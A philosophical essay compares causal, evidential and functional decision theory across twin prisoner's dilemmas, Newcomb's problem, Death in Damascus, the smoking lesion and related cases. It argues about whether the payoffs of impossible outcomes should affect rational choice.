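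They also lack a rule for tracing the consequences of a change. If the agent's algorithm has a different output, so does any program that explicitly refers to it. But other programs, such as the algorithm of a player who relies on a rough model of the agent, may correlate with it without referring to it. We don't know how the change should affect those. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by assuming that the agent already has a correct graph.

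The second attempt replaces the graph with a search for proofs. Treat the whole situation as a program \(E\), whose output is the agent's payoff and which contains the agent's own program \(A\). The procedure goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst. For each payoff \(o\), it goes through the acts and checks whether Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves

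\[
A() = a \;\rightarrow\; E() = o.
\]

It returns the first act for which there is a proof. With the standard payoffs and an exact copy, the search runs like this:

- For $1,001,000, there is no proof for either act, because the copy's move always matches.
- For $1,000,000, there is a proof for cooperating: if \(A\) returns "cooperate", so does the copy, and \(E\) returns $1,000,000.
- The procedure stops and returns "cooperate".

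Nobody has to identify the copies beforehand, because the proof does that. The procedure needs a way to tell whether a proof exists, which no real computer can do in general. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best act, not a practical program. They are more concerned that the procedure needs a proof of a definite payoff, so it has trouble when chance affects the result or when the other players are searching for proofs about the agent.

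The principle of explosion causes a deeper problem. Suppose we use the procedure to find the best act for a very simple program that always cooperates, playing against its copy. Arithmetic proves that this program doesn't defect. It therefore proves that *if* the program defects, the payoff is $1,001,000, because anything follows from a false assumption. This is the best payoff on the list, so the procedure recommends defecting. It has given the lone defector's payoff to a program whose copy would have matched it. (Soares and Fallenstein make the point with a program that always returns "Low", for which the procedure may recommend "Med" although "High" would lead to a better outcome.)

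The problem disappears if \(A\) is the search procedure itself, evaluating its own options. If arithmetic could prove that the procedure will not defect, it could also prove, by explosion, that defecting pays $1,001,000. There is no such proof for cooperating, so the procedure would defect, contradicting the proof that it won't. So if arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove in advance that the procedure will not defect, and the search ends with the genuine proof for cooperating. This gives some formal support to Yudkowsky's distinction, since the method works for an agent who can't prove beforehand which option she will reject. But it doesn't explain in general what would happen if some other algorithm had a different output.

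Even when all the required proofs exist, the results can be odd. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game in which a human and an agent who can predict him perfectly each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote; otherwise, both get nothing. The human writes 9, confident that the agent will foresee it. She does and writes 1, so her greater ability to predict leaves her worse off.

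A third possibility is to calculate expected utility conditional on the logical fact that \(A\) returns \(a\). This would cover cases that involve chance, but a false logical statement should have probability zero, and ordinary probabilities conditional on it are then undefined. Soares and Fallenstein are not sure that a satisfactory general method exists. Yudkowsky and Soares are more optimistic, because they consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical and note that people seem to manage such reasoning fairly well.

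For exact copies, the lack of a theory of counterpossibles may seem unimportant, because the agent only has to answer whether her twin's move would change if their function's output did. It would be strange if a good theory implied that it wouldn't. But such a theory would not settle the dispute with causal decision theorists, who doubt that an agent should ask about the function's output at all.

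### What does the player control?

A causal decision theorist can argue as follows. The player controls only one body or machine. Her deliberation leads to one button press, which leads to a payoff. It is a theorem that \(f\) returns a particular output on \(x\), and pressing a button can't make a theorem true. Her twin's move follows from the same theorem, but the twin's own machine produces it, and she can't affect that machine.

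Yudkowsky argues that if we can regard ourselves as controlling our physical acts, we may as well regard ourselves as controlling the type of decision we make. On his view, a logical decision theorist needn't say that deliberation changes mathematics. The player doesn't alter a theorem that was previously different, just as an agent in a deterministic world doesn't alter a future that was previously different. In both cases, she finds out the answer by working it out.

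This reply works against anyone who says that the player can't control \(f(x)\) because its value was already settled, since in a deterministic machine her own button press was already settled too. But the causal decision theorist can instead point out that the player's deliberation causes her button press and doesn't cause the theorem or the twin's move. This distinction isn't arbitrary, though Yudkowsky can still argue that it is unhelpful.

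He also argues that causal calculations give the wrong numbers. We can compare the value an agent calculates for the act she goes on to perform with what she gets. Suppose she begins with a credence of 2/3 that her twin will cooperate. Defecting is then worth about $667,667 by the causal calculation. But when she defects, her twin does too, and she gets $1,000.

In the twin case, she can fix this error, because her causal values change as she makes up her mind, as they did with the replica. Once she notices that she is going to defect, she values defecting at $1,000, which is correct, and cooperating at nothing. (In some other problems, each recalculation reverses the previous one, and the agent may never settle.) She and a logical decision theorist still disagree about the act she didn't choose. She thinks cooperating would have got her nothing, and the logical decision theorist thinks it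 would have got her $1,000,000. No observation can decide between them, because no copy ever cooperates while its twin defects, and this copy did not cooperate.

Yudkowsky stresses that there are no alternative worlds we can inspect to check whether a conditional of this kind is true. He uses this point to defend logical decision theorists against the charge that they believe something false about what their choices bring about, but it applies equally to causal decision theorists. He can still argue that causal decision theory is a bad way to make decisions, and his main reason is that two copies who use it get $1,000 each when they could have had $1,000,000 each.

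### The programmer's choice

The two sides do agree about someone who chooses from outside the game. Suppose a programmer is writing the single program that both machines will run, and she will receive one machine's payoff. She gets $1,000,000 if the program cooperates and $1,000 if it defects. A causal decision theorist tells her to make it cooperate, because what she writes causes both moves. She has no mismatched outcomes to consider, since the two machines can't make different moves when they run the same program.

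Now suppose the program is already running on both machines, and she can change the code on only one. Whatever the other machine does, she gets $1,000 more by making the one she can change defect. Soares and Fallenstein agree that causal decision theory gives the right answer here. If she changes one copy, the two machines no longer run the same program, so all four outcomes are possible.

Soares and Fallenstein then give the agent herself the chance to rewrite her code:

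1. The agent may change her own program.
2. Someone copies her.
3. Each copy may change its own program.
4. The copies play a prisoner's dilemma against each other.

At step 1, a causal decision theorist advises her to become an agent who will cooperate with her copy, because the change will carry over to both players. If she misses that chance, he advises each copy at step 3 to stay as it is and defect, because changing one copy will not affect the other. Her preferences and the payoffs are the same at both steps. Yudkowsky describes a similar agent who at seven in the morning gains the power to rewrite herself. By causal standards, she should rewrite herself to cooperate with copies made after seven and defect against copies made earlier.

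Logical decision theorists regard this as a serious defect because they think a theory of rational choice should not advise people to stop following it as soon as they can. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept the inconsistency over time as rational. In their defense, rewriting the program before the copying affects two later moves, while rewriting it afterwards affects only one. Someone who cares about effects should treat these choices differently, as the programmer does.

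The programmer's case therefore doesn't show that a copy should cooperate, because a copy at step 4 isn't writing a program for anyone. But it does make the disagreement more precise. Everyone accepts that the mismatched outcomes matter to a programmer whose choice fixes only one move, but not to a programmer whose choice fixes both. A logical decision theorist thinks a copy should choose as if she were programming both machines, because her twin will reach the same conclusion she does. A causal decision theorist thinks she should choose as if she were programming only one, because her conclusion causes only her own move.

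## The same copies with different unreachable payoffs

When two exact copies play with the standard payoffs, neither ever collects the lone defector's $1,001,000 or cooperates alone and gets nothing. The organizer can therefore change either of those sums without changing the payoffs a copy can receive. Joint cooperation still pays $1,000,000 each and joint defection $1,000 each. Both copies read the same new rules before they move, so the change may affect what they do, but their moves still match because they are two runs of one deterministic program.

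### Altering the table

First, let the organizer raise the lone cooperator's payoff from nothing to $2,000.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $1,000,000 | $2,000 |
| **Defect** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Defecting is still $1,000 better if the copy cooperates, but now it is $1,000 worse if the copy defects. Neither act dominates. (Game theorists call a game with this order of payoffs Chicken.) If \(p\) is the player's credence that her copy cooperates, the causal calculation gives

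\[
EU(\text{defect}) - EU(\text{cooperate}) = 1{,}000\,p - 1{,}000\,(1-p) = 2{,}000\,p - 1{,}000,
\]

so CDT tells her to defect if \(p\) is above one half and to cooperate if it is below.

This is awkward advice for someone who is certain of a match, because her credence that the copy will cooperate equals her credence that she will. CDT recommends defecting if she leans towards cooperating, and cooperating if she leans towards defecting. Her credence is stable only at \(p = 1/2\), where the causal value of each act is $501,000. But a copy can receive only $1,000,000 or $1,000, which average $500,500, so the other $500 comes from the mismatched outcomes.

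Now suppose the organizer also cuts the lone defector's payoff to $999,000.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $1,000,000 | $2,000 |
| **Defect** | $999,000 | $1,000 |

Cooperating is $1,000 better in both columns. It dominates, and CDT recommends it whatever the player thinks her copy will do.

There is one more combination, in which only the lone defector's payoff changes. Here the causal advice confirms whatever the player was inclined to do:

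| Lone cooperator gets | Lone defector gets | Dominant act | CDT's advice | LDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,001,000 | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| $2,000 | $1,001,000 | None | Defect if \(p > 1/2\), cooperate if \(p < 1/2\) | Cooperate |
| $2,000 | $999,000 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| $0 | $999,000 | None | Cooperate if \(p > 1/2\), defect if \(p < 1/2\) | Cooperate |

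In every row, a logical decision theorist compares $1,000,000 with $1,000. An evidential decision theorist who is certain of a match does the same.

The changes could be much smaller. If a lone defector gets $1,000,001 and a lone cooperator gets $999, defecting dominates by a dollar. Changing each payment by $2, to $999,999 and $1,001, makes cooperating dominate by a dollar and so reverses what CDT recommends. Two copies that follow its advice then earn $1,000,000 each instead of $1,000, although neither ever receives either of the altered payments.

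### Should impossible outcomes matter?

Oesterheld (2017), in *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes*, proposes that impossible outcomes should not affect a decision. He was looking for a way to make progress in the debate over Newcomb's problem, where each side finds its own solution obvious. The principle applies to decisions in general, so one can assess it without first deciding how many boxes to take.

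With a perfect predictor, it bears directly on Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is merely reliable will now and then leave a one-boxer with an empty box, but a perfect one never does, and never lets a two-boxer find the million. Suppose the organizer promises $2,000 to anyone who takes one box and finds it empty, and charges $2,000 to anyone who takes both and finds the million. She will never pay the first sum or collect the second. We can then argue as follows:

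1. With the bonus and the charge in force, one-boxing is $1,000 better whatever the predictor has done, so the agent should take one box.
2. The original problem differs from this one only in the payoffs of impossible outcomes.
3. The payoffs of impossible outcomes should not affect a choice.
4. So the agent should take one box in the original problem too.

Causal decision theorists already accept the first step, because it is their own dominance argument. But the argument can also start from the original problem. Two-boxing dominates there, so by the third step the agent should also take both boxes when the bonus and the charge apply, even though one-boxing then dominates. Someone who accepts both causal dominance and the irrelevance of impossible outcomes therefore contradicts herself. The altered table shows that she must give up one of these principles, but it doesn't show which one.

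Yudkowsky and Soares think it should be causal dominance. They imagine Carl, who follows CDT, walking away from a perfect predictor with $1,000. Asked what would have happened if he had taken one box, Carl says he would have left with nothing and is glad he took both. In the outcome he describes, a perfect predictor has made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares think causal decision theorists err by imagining that too many correlations between an act and the rest of the world are broken, while evidential decision theorists cannot imagine breaking any, which they also consider an error.

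The altered payoffs make Carl's position look stranger. If the organizer had promised the $2,000 bonus, Carl would have to say that taking one box would have got him $2,000, and he would regret taking two. So whether he is pleased with his choice depends on the size of a bonus that nobody receives when the predictor is perfect.

### Fines that nobody pays

Causal decision theorists can reply that agents never receive the payoffs of the acts they reject, but those payoffs still matter to the choice. If the fine for parking outside a fire station is so high that nobody parks there, nobody pays it. Drivers still need to take the fine into account, because a driver who ignored it might park there and be fined.

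A similar exchange took place over *“Fake Options” in Newcomb’s Problem*, an online post that draws the one-boxer's table with "not possible" in both mismatched cells and describes attention to those cells as an epistemic failure. One reply, which draws on Gary Drescher's work, is that an agent has to consider impossible things in order to decide at all. (The post is also too quick to write "not possible". Its predictor has been right 100 times out of 100, which makes a mismatch unlikely but doesn't rule it out.)

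The parking fine shows that "impossible" can't just mean "not going to happen", and an example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows that it can't mean "has zero credence" either. Eve, who follows evidential decision theory (EDT), can take either a $1 bill or a $100 bill and is certain that she will take the $1. EDT can't evaluate an act that has zero credence, so she takes the $1. She shouldn't ignore the $100, so a principle that excludes outcomes because they have zero credence would be a bad one.

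The driver could park and get a fine, and Eve could take the larger bill. A copy, however, knows before she has any idea what she will do that she won't defect while her twin cooperates. The principle should therefore concern pairs of an act and a state, and ignore what the agent knows about which act she will choose. This also protects it from the objection that a deterministic program has only one possible output, because a player who knows her program's output knows which act she will choose.

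### Impossible given what?

The principle also has to be qualified, because the outcomes a player should ignore can depend only on what she knows when she chooses. Suppose the two machines run the same program but she doesn't know this. A mismatch is impossible, but she has no reason to ignore it.

This causes trouble for logical decision theorists in a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at detecting lies offers to take her to the city if she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. For simplicity, suppose he is never wrong. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Under both CDT and EDT, she should keep her money once she is in the city, since she is already safe. If she knows beforehand that she would keep it, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her behind. Under functional decision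 theory she should pay, because the theory evaluates the policy the driver was responding to.

When she reaches the cash machine, she knows that she was not left in the desert. But under functional decision theory, her choice still depends on how bad being left there would have been. If it had meant only a long walk, worth $500 to avoid, the theory implies that she should keep the $1,000. So if "impossible" means "impossible given everything the agent knows when she acts", functional decision theorists violate the principle too. To avoid this, they need to apply the principle to what she knows *before* she makes observations that depend on someone's prediction of her choice.

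Copies in sealed rooms don't observe anything of that kind, so the two versions agree about them. For their case, we can put the principle like this:

> Changing the payoff for an act in some state should not change an agent's choice if what she is certain of, setting aside which act she will choose, leaves the act open but rules out the act and state occurring together.

This wording lets the driver consider the fine and Eve consider the $100. It requires the same choice for all four sets of payoffs, the standard one and the three altered ones, so CDT violates it. It doesn't specify which choice, so always cooperating and always defecting would both satisfy it. It also excludes impossible pairs regardless of why they are impossible, which not every logical decision theorist will want.

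The principle may seem to apply only when a match is certain, and so not to real predictors, but it can be extended naturally. If the chance of a mismatch is one in a million whichever act the player chooses, then raising the lone cooperator's payoff by $2,000 should add only a fifth of a cent to the value of cooperating. But weighting every outcome by its probability given the act is just EDT. The exact principle is weaker, and one can accept it without accepting the extension.

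### Does the principle beg the question against CDT?

A causal decision theorist thinks that what would happen if she acted matters, even if she is certain it won't happen. She will say that the principle just denies this. That alone doesn't make the principle question-begging, since any argument against a theory needs a premise that the theory's supporters reject. It would be question-begging if already rejecting causal decision theory were the only reason to accept it.

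The obvious independent support comes from ordinary decisions. Suppose somebody forgot to put ticket 51 in a raffle drum. A buyer who knows this has no reason to care whether the prize for ticket 51 is a car or a toaster. But the prize doesn't matter under CDT either, because buying ticket 51 would not put it in the drum. Two principles fit the raffle: we should ignore outcomes that can't happen, or we should ignore outcomes that wouldn't happen whatever we did. Ordinary cases don't distinguish between them, because an outcome that can't happen is usually also one that no available act would bring about. The principles give different results only in cases involving twins, predictors and the like, where the parties already disagree.

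Causal decision theorists also have a general principle, which Schwarz calls Could-Have-Done-Better. It forbids an act whenever there is a specific alternative that the agent knows would leave her better off. With the standard payoffs, it requires a copy to defect. This principle is at least as plausible as the irrelevance of impossible outcomes, and a logical decision theorist could equally object that it begs the question against her.

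Could-Have-Done-Better also needs the same kind of qualification. In the first altered table, if a copy has settled on cooperating, she knows that defecting would make her $1,000 better off. If she has settled on defecting, she knows the same about cooperating. The principle then forbids both acts, though she has to do one of them. To avoid this, we can again ignore what she knows about her own choice. The principle then forbids neither act in the altered game, but with the standard payoffs it still forbids cooperating.

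Noonan, in *Two-boxing is irrational*, gives a more direct reason to favor one-boxing. Once a two-boxer has concluded that he will take both boxes, Noonan says, the only aim that could justify his choice is to get more than he *would* get if he took one. Noonan argues that such an aim can justify an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it gives him an aim he can describe without the "would". A one-boxer has an aim he can describe that way, which is to get a million dollars, but Noonan thinks the two-boxer has none.

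A two-boxer might answer that he aims to get all the money in front of him. He can state this aim without using "would", and he will achieve it. But it is an odd aim, because most people want all the money on a table only because that normally means having more. Noonan's demand therefore has some force, but it relies on the claim that a comparison with what would have happened can't justify an act by itself, and a causal decision theorist will deny that. So the principle doesn't beg the question, but it gives a committed causal decision theorist little reason to change her mind.

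### Duplicates who would do better to differ

In the altered game where neither act dominates, the causal decision theorist cannot defend her choice by pointing out that it is better in every column. Schwarz, in *A puzzle for causal decision theory*, posted in 2008, gives a simpler game of this kind. Both players receive the same amount:

| | Other picks option 1 | Other picks option 2 |
|---|---|---|
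| **Pick option 1** | 0 | 2 |
| **Pick option 2** | 2 | 1 |

The players are perfect duplicates in duplicate surroundings in a deterministic universe, and they are certain of this. They will therefore either both pick option 1 and get 0 or both pick option 2 and get 1. Schwarz thinks option 2 is better. He would like this to follow from CDT, but he isn't sure how it can.

Let \(q\) be a player's credence that the other picks option 2. The causal value of option 1 is \(2q\), and that of option 2 is \(2(1-q) + q = 2 - q\). These are equal when \(q = 2/3\). CDT recommends option 1 when \(q\) is higher than this and option 2 when it is lower. As in the altered dilemma, becoming confident of making either choice favors the other. For example, if a player becomes confident that she will pick option 2, she becomes confident that her duplicate will too, which gives option 1 the higher causal value.

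At \(q = 2/3\), the causal value of either option is 4/3, which is more than duplicates can ever get. If their shared program uses a random-number routine to pick option 2 with probability 2/3, both runs draw the same number. Each player then gets 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2/3, half the causal value.

The figure of 4/3 would be correct if the players could really differ. Give each of them her own fair die, and let each pick option 2 with probability \(y\). Then each can expect

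\[
2 \cdot 2y(1-y) + y^2 = 4y - 3y^2,
\]

which is highest when \(y = 2/3\), where it equals 4/3. A logical decision theorist with a die of her own would therefore mix in exactly this proportion. One commenter on Schwarz's post made the same point with a coin. Mixing evenly appears to be worth 1.25 each, but two duplicates will both toss heads or both toss tails, so it doesn't help them.

According to Schwarz, CDT counts an outcome in which the duplicates differ because of how we evaluate conditionals about what would have happened. Suppose both players in fact pick option 2, and we ask what would have happened if one of them, Row, had picked option 1. We look for the possible world most like ours in which Row does so. In that world, a small miracle (a local breach of the laws of nature) happens in Row's brain. We have no reason to add a second miracle in the other player's brain, so she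 still picks option 2, and Row gets a payoff of 2. But if Row really does pick option 1, no miracle will have happened, and the other player will have picked option 1 too.

Schwarz wonders whether we should look instead at the most similar world that is *doxastically* possible, meaning compatible with what the player is certain of. He also asks whether a good chance of leading to some result can justify a move if the player is certain that the result will never occur. With his restriction, the most similar world in which Row picks option 1 is one where both players pick it and get nothing. Option 2 then comes out best, as Schwarz wanted.

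But the same restriction would change the verdict in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Among the worlds compatible with what a copy is certain of, the nearest one where she cooperates is one where her twin cooperates too. So under the restriction she should cooperate, and she should also take one box from a perfect predictor. Schwarz finds option 2 in his game more compelling than one-boxing with a perfect predictor, and he suggests that the difference may be that his game has no stable solution. A causal decision theorist could try to use this to recommend option 2 in Schwarz's game but defection in the twin prisoner's dilemma, by holding the other player's choice fixed only when that leads to a stable choice.

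The altered tables make this an unattractive compromise. If a lone cooperator gets $999 and a lone defector gets $1,001,000, defecting dominates and is stable. Raise the $999 to $1,001, and no choice is stable. On the compromise view, a copy should defect in the first game and cooperate in the second, because of a $2 change in a payment she is certain never to receive. (Schwarz later found the puzzle in papers that Reed Richter published in the 1980s, but he wasn't convinced by Richter's treatment of it.)

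Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, also restricts attention to possible worlds, but he wants to keep more of CDT. On his account, an option is worth choosing to the extent that a good outcome is probable in possible worlds where the agent takes it and everything her decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is. He replaces the causal dominance principle with a restricted one. Still, he thinks that Newcomb cases support CDT and that a different set of examples, due to Arif Ahmed, supports EDT. So a philosopher who objects to counting impossible outcomes can still favor two-boxing, depending on which facts she thinks a supposition should hold fixed.

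### An appointment with Death

In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, CDT's use of unreachable outcomes appears to cost the agent much more. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo and meets Death there the next day, as Death had expected all along. Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the story into decision theory in 1978. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the world is deterministic and Death is a perfect predictor who works from an appointment book. The agent values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing costs $1,000.

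If we count that $1,000 as a gain from staying, the table contains the four standard payoffs in a new arrangement:

| | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay in Damascus** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **Flee to Aleppo** | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Death will be wherever the agent is, so she can receive only $1,000 for staying or nothing for fleeing. Yudkowsky and Soares think she should obviously stay, since she will die either way and staying saves her $1,000.

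CDT doesn't give this advice. Let \(d\) be the agent's credence that Death will be in Damascus. The causal value of staying is \(1{,}001{,}000 - 1{,}000{,}000\,d\), and that of fleeing is \(1{,}000{,}000\,d\). If she expects to stay, \(d\) is close to 1 and she should flee, but if she expects to flee, she should stay. Yudkowsky and Soares list four possible responses: she can deceive herself about where she is going, keep changing her mind until Death arrives, stop at an arbitrary point, or become stably uncertain about her own choice.

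James Joyce defended the last of these in 2012. As Yudkowsky and Soares report his view, she should keep revising her credences until she is indifferent between the acts she might still perform. The two causal values are equal at \(d = 0.5005\), so she ends up giving 50.05% to Damascus and 49.95% to Aleppo. She can then choose using a random-number routine that Death can predict but she can't.

This answers the complaint that CDT never reaches a decision. It also explains why she shouldn't act on her first calculation. Her inclinations are evidence about where Death will be, and if she acts before taking them into account, she ignores evidence she already has. Causal decision theorists can add, with Gibbard and Harper, that any reason the man has for thinking he will go to one city is a reason for going to the other, so the instability comes from his predicament. Armendt, another causal decision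 theorist, finds ratifiability (the requirement that a choice still look best once one has made it) interesting, but in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* he denies that CDT needs it, or any other extra principle, to avoid critics' counterexamples.

Even after the agent reaches this balance, she will flee about half the time and waste $1,000. A causal decision theorist may not mind this small loss, since each act is causally as good as the other. But Yudkowsky and Soares then let her buy a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict how it will land, so if she lets it decide where she goes, she has an even chance of living.

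With the coin, she can expect $500,500, less the $1. Without it, she can expect about $500, because she will certainly die and will save the $1,000 about half the time. But at \(d = 0.5005\) the causal value of choosing without the coin is also $500,500, because CDT treats her choice as independent of where Death is. By her calculation the coin adds nothing, so she refuses to pay for it. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize that she has no false beliefs about her prospects. She knows that she will die without the coin and might live with it, but she doesn't base her decision on that knowledge. In Schwarz's game, too, a causal decision theorist who had settled on \(q = 2/3\) would pay nothing for two separate dice, though the dice would double the duplicates' average earnings.

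When two-boxers explained why they weren't rich, they compared only people who faced the same contents of the opaque box, and among those people the two-boxers always did better. That reply doesn't work here. Suppose many people meet Death, and some of them buy the coin:

| | Average if Death waits in Damascus | Average if Death waits in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the coin** | $1,000 | $0 |
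| **With the coin, after paying $1** | $500,499 | $500,499 |

The people with the coin do far better in both columns. A causal decision theorist can still object that the comparison is biased. When Death waits in Damascus, everyone without a coin stayed there, so the table doesn't show what would have happened to someone without a coin who had fled. According to CDT, she would have lived and been $499,501 better off than the average person with a coin.

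This is consistent, but it is harder to accept than the defence of two-boxing against a fallible predictor, where some two-boxers did find the million. Nobody has ever escaped Death without a coin. The agent turns down an even chance of survival because she values choosing for herself just as highly, and almost all of that value comes from outcomes she is certain she can't reach without the coin.

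## A perfect correlation without shared reasoning

When two exact copies play each other, each is certain that their moves will match and knows that they run the same program. Logical decision theorists ignore the mismatched outcomes in this case, but either the certainty or the shared program could justify doing so. To tell which, we need a problem with the same payoffs and the same certainty, in which nothing else runs the agent's program.

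### The smoking lesion

In the 1950s, as people learned that smokers get cancer much more often than non-smokers, tobacco companies suggested that smoking didn't cause the cancer. Instead, they proposed, a genetic disposition causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. As Schwarz notes in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the companies assumed that anyone who believed this would keep smoking, but evidential decision theory (EDT) seems to imply that such a person should stop.

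The smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms (1980), replaces the gene with a lesion. In their version, 99% of people with the lesion get a fatal lung cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000.

| | Healthy | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **Abstain** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
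| **Smoke** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the four numbers from the twin case, with abstaining in place of cooperating and good health in place of a cooperative twin.

Now make the correlation perfect. Everyone with the lesion smokes and gets cancer, and nobody else does either. The agent is certain of this, so she gives zero credence to smoking in good health and to abstaining while ill. If she is undecided and gives the other two outcomes a credence of 0.5 each, the theories value her options as follows:

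| | Abstain | Smoke |
|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| **CDT** | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| **FDT** | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Functional decision theory (FDT) gives the same answer as causal decision theory (CDT) here because the agent's health would be the same whatever her decision function returned. A functional decision theorist values smoking at $501,000, and $500,500 of that comes from smoking in good health, which she is certain will not happen.

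Her choice also depends on payments that will never be made. Suppose an insurer promises $2,000 to any abstainer who gets cancer and charges $2,000 to any smoker who stays healthy. No such people exist, but abstaining is now $1,000 better in both columns, so FDT recommends it. FDT therefore violates the principle that the payoffs of impossible outcomes should not matter, as CDT does when the players are copies. Functional decision theorists are imagining a perfectly reliable lesion failing to produce its usual effects, although they find it odd that Carl imagines a perfect predictor making a mistake.

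So a functional decision theorist playing against a copy ignores the mismatched outcomes because the two players share a computation. Being certain that an outcome won't occur isn't enough reason for her to ignore it, and she needs some way of telling when two players share a computation.

### Can the correlation be perfect?

One might object that no lesion could behave like this. If 100 of 1,000 evidential decision theorists have the lesion, and all 1,000 reason to the same answer and abstain, then those 100 get cancer despite abstaining, which was supposed to be impossible. If 1,000 functional decision theorists all smoke, and 100 of them have the lesion, the other 900 smoke and stay healthy. In both groups, you can't tell from a person's choice whether she has the lesion.

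Yudkowsky and Soares make this objection themselves. An evidential decision theorist's beliefs about the lesion would be accurate only if she unknowingly lived among people who decide differently from her. They call the problem badly confused and advise philosophers to abandon it.

They do, however, give a version in which the correlation can survive. The lesion works by changing what the agent wants: with it she values smoking at $1,000, and without it at minus $1. She doesn't know which of these desires she has. There are then two decision functions, one for each set of desires, and the lesion determines which of them controls her body. Functional decision theorists with the lesion smoke and those without it abstain, though they all follow the same theory. (This doesn't help evidential decision theorists. As long as they believe in the correlation, they all abstain, and the correlation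 disappears.)

Suppose the agent in fact has the desires of a smoker, and let \(p\) be her credence that she has the lesion. The output of the smoker's function matters only if she has it, so with a perfect correlation her two options are worth

\[
EU(\text{smoke}) = 1{,}000\,p + 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p), \qquad EU(\text{abstain}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p).
\]

Smoking is better by \(1{,}000\,p\). Smoking in good health no longer gets any weight, because people without the lesion run the other function and abstain. But abstaining while ill still has weight \(p\) in the value of abstaining, even though she is certain that it won't happen either. So if the insurer pays ill abstainers $2,000, she should abstain.

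Ellery Eells objected that an agent who is unsure what she wants is unrealistic. A real smoker would feel the desire before deciding, so she would learn nothing more about the lesion from her choice. Similarly, a player who knows her own inclination may learn nothing more about her replica by choosing. Philosophers call this the "tickle defence" of EDT, because it relies on the lesion causing a noticeable tickle, and it allows some evidential decision theorists to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the same defence can lead to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is a drawback for those who like EDT's advice elsewhere.

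The defence also works poorly when the correlation is perfect. If the tickle makes the agent certain that she has the lesion, and everyone with the lesion smokes, she is certain that she will smoke. Probabilities conditional on abstaining are then undefined, so EDT can't assign a value to abstaining. A case with a perfect correlation therefore needs an agent who can't detect her own desires, which Eells found unrealistic.

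Another problem from Yudkowsky and Soares avoids this difficulty. A homeowner hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and drafts a letter asking for $1,000. She sends it only if exactly one of two things holds: the house has no termites and the homeowner will pay, or it has termites and she will not. If we add $1,001,000 to every outcome, which doesn't affect any comparison, someone who has received the letter faces a familiar table:

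| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Refuse** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The letter means that either the house has termites and she will refuse to pay, or it has none and she will pay. Under EDT she should pay, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites, no matter how well she knows her own desires. Under CDT she should refuse, because paying won't remove any termites.

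FDT also tells her to refuse, but for a different reason. The predictor does model her decision, so the function's output affects whether the letter arrives, but not whether there are termites. If the prior probability of termites is \(t\), a policy of paying costs her \(1{,}000\,(1-t)\) more on average than refusing. To reach this figure, she has to count outcomes in which no letter came, even though she is holding the letter. Here too, a functional decision theorist counts outcomes that the agent knows will not happen, and this does not require anyone to be ignorant of her own desires.

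### What makes two computations the same?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a predictor builds a model of the agent and reasons about what she will do, while a lesion does neither. They also describe Yudkowsky's practical way to tell the two apart, which is to ask whether a causal decision theorist would bind herself in advance if she could. She will gladly commit to taking one box before the predictor examines her, but she won't commit to abstaining before the cancer develops, because she would give up a pleasure and be no healthier.

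This works only where the commitment has a causal effect. If two calculators are on opposite sides of the universe, altering one would not alter the other. To apply FDT to machines like these, an agent has to know which function each computes.

William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is always a fact about which computation a machine performs. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means what it means here, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each sum. If people there use the sign for positive numbers, it computes the same sums as ours in a different notation. MacAskill thinks that nothing in the machines themselves determines which description is correct. Whether FDT recommends one-boxing could then depend on how we interpret the symbols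 inside the predictor.

He also worries that we might find an agent's algorithm in too many places. Most accounts of physical computation allow one process to run many algorithms at once. If some process underlying the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's decision procedure, she would have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined choosing differently.

Demski, who commented on a draft, replies that probabilities are already partly subjective for a Bayesian, and that judgments about what depends on an algorithm could be subjective too. He says he needs facts about computation for other reasons too, such as to say whether an organism is suffering. He agrees that a satisfactory account must not imply that the economy varies with one person's choice, but he doesn't have such an account.

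The example of the calculators has a more direct reply. Suppose someone wires a copy's buttons in reverse, so that it cooperates whenever its program returns "defect". If the player cooperates, the copy defects and she gets nothing. If she defects, it cooperates and she gets $1,001,000. A functional decision theorist should therefore defect. She only has to know how the copy's move is related to her function's output, not whether the copy still runs her algorithm or whether the two outputs count as the same.

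By itself, though, this reply is too broad. A perfectly reliable lesion is also related to the agent's choice by a simple rule, since it is present exactly when she smokes. If any fixed rule were enough, functional decision theorists would have to abstain from smoking. They need a condition that the reversed copy meets and the lesion does not.

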